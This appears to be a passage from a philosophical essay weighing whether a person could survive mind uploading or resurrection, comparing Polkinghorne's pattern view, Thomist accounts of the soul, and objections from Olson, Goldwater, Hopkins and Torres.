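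Polkinghorne thought science was moving back towards Aristotle, with scientists beginning to speak of energy and information where he had spoken of matter and form. His example is a model by the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, which can be pictured as a large array of light bulbs. Each bulb goes on or off depending on the state of two others. An array of 10,000 bulbs could in principle show about 10³⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, but if it starts at random, it soon settles into a cycle of only about 100. Polkinghorne concludes that we can't fully describe a complex system without describing its overall pattern. That seems right, but two arrays with the same wiring could go through the same cycle, so a pattern may explain how something behaves without determining which thing it is.

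Unlike Tipler, Polkinghorne rejects the idea that the mind is software. He thinks this idea can't explain what it is like to see red or feel hungry. He also cites John Searle's story of a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols in a book, without understanding a word. Polkinghorne would therefore have little reason to think a computer running the woman's program understood her life, let alone that it was her.

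Polkinghorne believed that the pattern dissolves at death, and that God remembers it and will embody it again at the resurrection. According to Closer To Truth's *Polkinghorne’s Dual-Aspect Monism*, he thought that the dead are not conscious in the meantime, and that they will rise in a new form of matter so that they don't die again. For Polkinghorne, God's memory connects the person who died with the person who rises, as the separated soul does for Aquinas. He preferred this view because it makes the hope of resurrection depend on God's faithfulness rather than on anything naturally immortal in us.

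But a memory of someone isn't part of her. A widower may remember his wife in great detail, but she doesn't go on existing in his mind. God's memory would be perfect, but greater accuracy doesn't obviously make a memory part of the person remembered. On Van Dyke's account of immanent causation, someone God built from memory would be starting a new life.

Swinburne objects that God could make a few thousand people with Polkinghorne's pattern, and only one of them could be Polkinghorne, so something other than the pattern would have to determine which one. He asks why we would still need the pattern if we knew what that was.

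Polkinghorne could answer this last question by saying that a risen man is the man who died if he has the dead man's pattern and nobody else has it. The second condition ensures that there is only one candidate, but we would still need the first to know who he was. This is the non-branching rule again, with the same drawback that a man's identity depends on whether God has made somebody else with his pattern.

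### This form and not another

Modern Thomists can sound much like Polkinghorne. Stump, in *Resurrection and the Separated Soul*, describes a substantial form as the configuration or organisation that gives a thing the powers of its species. She says form is dynamic, so a woman's form is more like the way her body works than like her outline. A materialist could accept nearly all of this. Matter passes through a living body while the body's organisation continues, and when that organisation is gone, a corpse is left.

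Suppose technicians run the woman's program on two computers. Steinhart would say that one soul is running in both, as two couples can dance the same waltz. A Thomist would say that her soul can't be in both, because it is a particular thing and not a type with many instances. On this view, her soul is more like one couple's performance of the waltz, which is separate from another couple's performance even if every step matches.

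On Stump's account, Socrates is this human being because he has this substantial form, and anything that has it is Socrates. The form is this one and not another because of the matter it organises. Two cats could be alike in every respect and still have separate forms, because each form organises matter in a different place. The same holds for human beings. Stump adds that Aquinas thinks God makes each human soul individually for the matter it will organise.

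The comparison with a performance breaks down at death, since a waltz can't continue without its dancers. A Thomist needs a soul that is as particular as a performance but can outlast the body. In *Vallicella on Immortal Souls*, Feser (2025) answers the philosopher Bill Vallicella, who doubts that a soul can meet both requirements. If matter is what makes a form particular, it is hard to see what keeps the form particular once the matter is gone.

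Aquinas's answer, which Stump quotes, is that a thing gets its existence and its individuality from the same source, and the soul gets its existence from God. The soul's individuality has some relation to the body but doesn't perish with it, just as a child may get her surname from her father and keep it after he dies. This reply is reasonable if the soul can exist by itself, but it gives no independent reason to think that it can.

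Stump's account also seems circular. She says that particular matter makes a soul the particular soul it is, but also that a risen body has the same matter as before because the same soul organises it. She could avoid the circle by saying that the matter explains which soul it is at the start, and that from then on the soul explains which matter is its own.

If Thomists are right about souls, even a complete record of how the woman's body was organised would fit any other form exactly like hers, so running it again would not be enough to bring her back.

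### Can a pattern think?

Some enthusiasts for uploading say that a person is a pattern and doesn't merely have one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggests that he is "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time".

Olson asks which pattern that would be. A human body has many patterns at once, including the position of its limbs and the flow of material through its gut. If the woman was a pattern, she must have been the one that could think, and Olson has no idea what would make one of these patterns conscious and not the others. If a thing is conscious because it has the right pattern, then the woman's body, which can't be uploaded, would have been the conscious thing, because it had the pattern.

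He also argues that patterns never change. If we move some chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square itself doesn't become round. The woman did change when she woke up or lost her temper, so she wasn't a pattern.

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) suggests some replies, though he doesn't think they settle the matter. When a composer revises a symphony, the symphony itself changes, not just one performance of it. Even if patterns do nothing, a person who was a pattern might truly say "I can run fast", as dualists do while believing that only their bodies run. It may be unclear which pattern she would be, but material things raise a similar question. Any body contains many collections of atoms that differ from one another by a single atom, and it is hard to say which of them is the body.

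Goldwater is right that pattern theorists aren't the only ones with too many candidates. His point about running is less convincing, because a dualist who says that her body does the running still believes that she herself does the thinking. If the body did the thinking too, the pattern would have nothing left to do. It is also doubtful that a symphony changes when the composer revises it, since we might equally say that she has written a slightly different one and kept the title.

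Steinhart's theory suggests a better reply to Olson. In Steinhart's equation, the program *P* stays the same while the states it produces change, just as the rules of chess stay the same while the position on the board changes. So a person could be the running of a program rather than the program itself, and she could then think, wake up and lose her temper.

But this reply gives up what made patterns attractive. If two pairs of players make the same moves, they have still played two games. Likewise, if the woman was one run of a program, a second run would be somebody else. Olson accepts that people may be instances of patterns, since every concrete thing is an instance of some pattern, but he points out that this doesn't explain how anyone could get into a computer.

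### Novels and paintings

As a child, Goldwater couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent a piece of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. Eventually he realised that the machine was sending instructions for printing the same words on another page at the other end.

Similarly, Goldwater says, a novelist who wants her book to survive has no reason to care which copy does, but a painter won't be satisfied if someone destroys the canvas and keeps a perfect copy. Novels are abstract and can have many instances, while paintings are particular objects. He concludes that we could upload a mind only if it were like a novel. There could then be many instances of the woman, like copies of a book, and none would be more genuine than the rest. If her mind is a particular thing, he argues, even God couldn't put it in several bodies at once.

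He also thinks that Chalmers's gradual replacement of a brain isn't a kind of uploading. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit isn't a slow way of faxing it, because nobody else receives anything. So even if Dave could survive the slow replacement of his brain, this would give him no reason to expect to survive a scan.

Someone who thinks a person is a pattern can accept that the woman could have many instances. Two machines could then be two instances of one person without contradicting the logic of identity. If she were a pattern of this kind, copying all of it would be enough for her to exist again, and both the insufficiency claim and the impossibility claim would be false.

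Parfit thought it would be inappropriate to love a type the way we love a person. Goldwater replies that people do love a novel or a symphony itself, not just one copy or performance. Parfit also doubted that a type could love anyone back. Goldwater answers that if one person is a type then we all are, so the daughter would be as capable of love as her mother.

Pain is a harder case. Suppose one of the two machines has a toothache and the other feels fine. If both are the woman, she seems both to have a toothache and not to have one. A defender could say that the toothache belongs only to the instance, as a coffee stain belongs to one copy of a novel and not to the novel. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that the woman herself never felt a toothache or anything else. Yet when her daughter asks whether her mother is in pain, she is asking about something that can feel pain.

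### A soul by another name

The American philosopher Patrick Hopkins says he would love to be uploaded but doesn't think it would work. The physicist Mark Gubrud quotes the summary of a talk in which Hopkins accuses believers in uploading of treating the mind as "the functional equivalent of a soul". According to The New Atlantis (2010), Hopkins pointed out that they use metaphors that describe the mind as an object inside the brain that someone could take out and put somewhere else.

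An essay from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reconstructs his argument:

1. Transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, are materialists.
2. Materialists don't think that the mind is a thing separate from the brain.
3. To transfer a mind from a brain to a computer, it would have to be a separate thing.
4. So transhumanists can't consistently believe in transferring minds.

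Hopkins argues that people who hope to escape death need "transfer" to be more than a figure of speech, because they want the very same mind to end up in the computer. Ordinary usage supports him. Chia (2023), a theologian who compares uploading with resurrection in *Digital Immortality?*, notes that uploading a file generally means copying it, not moving it.

A better answer is to reject the second step. Many materialists think that the mind is a way of organising matter, and that different matter could be organised in the same way. *Why “Why Transhumanism Won’t Work” Won’t Work* (Torres, 2010) illustrates this with a letter H made of red dots. If blue dots replace the red ones in the same places, the H remains, and nothing immaterial has passed from the old dots to the new. A materialist can therefore think that the mind is a pattern without believing in souls.

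This clears uploaders of the charge of secretly being dualists, but it doesn't show that anyone would survive uploading. If you print a second H next to the first, you have the same letter twice, but the first mark stays where it was. Torres agrees, and thinks an upload of his mind would be conscious but would not be him, because a person also needs some continuity in space and time.

Hopkins's comparison may even credit patterns with too much. Swinburne uses the soul to explain both how Alexandra could leave her body and why she could be only one of the two patients who remember her childhood. A pattern could also leave her body, but it could be in both patients at once.
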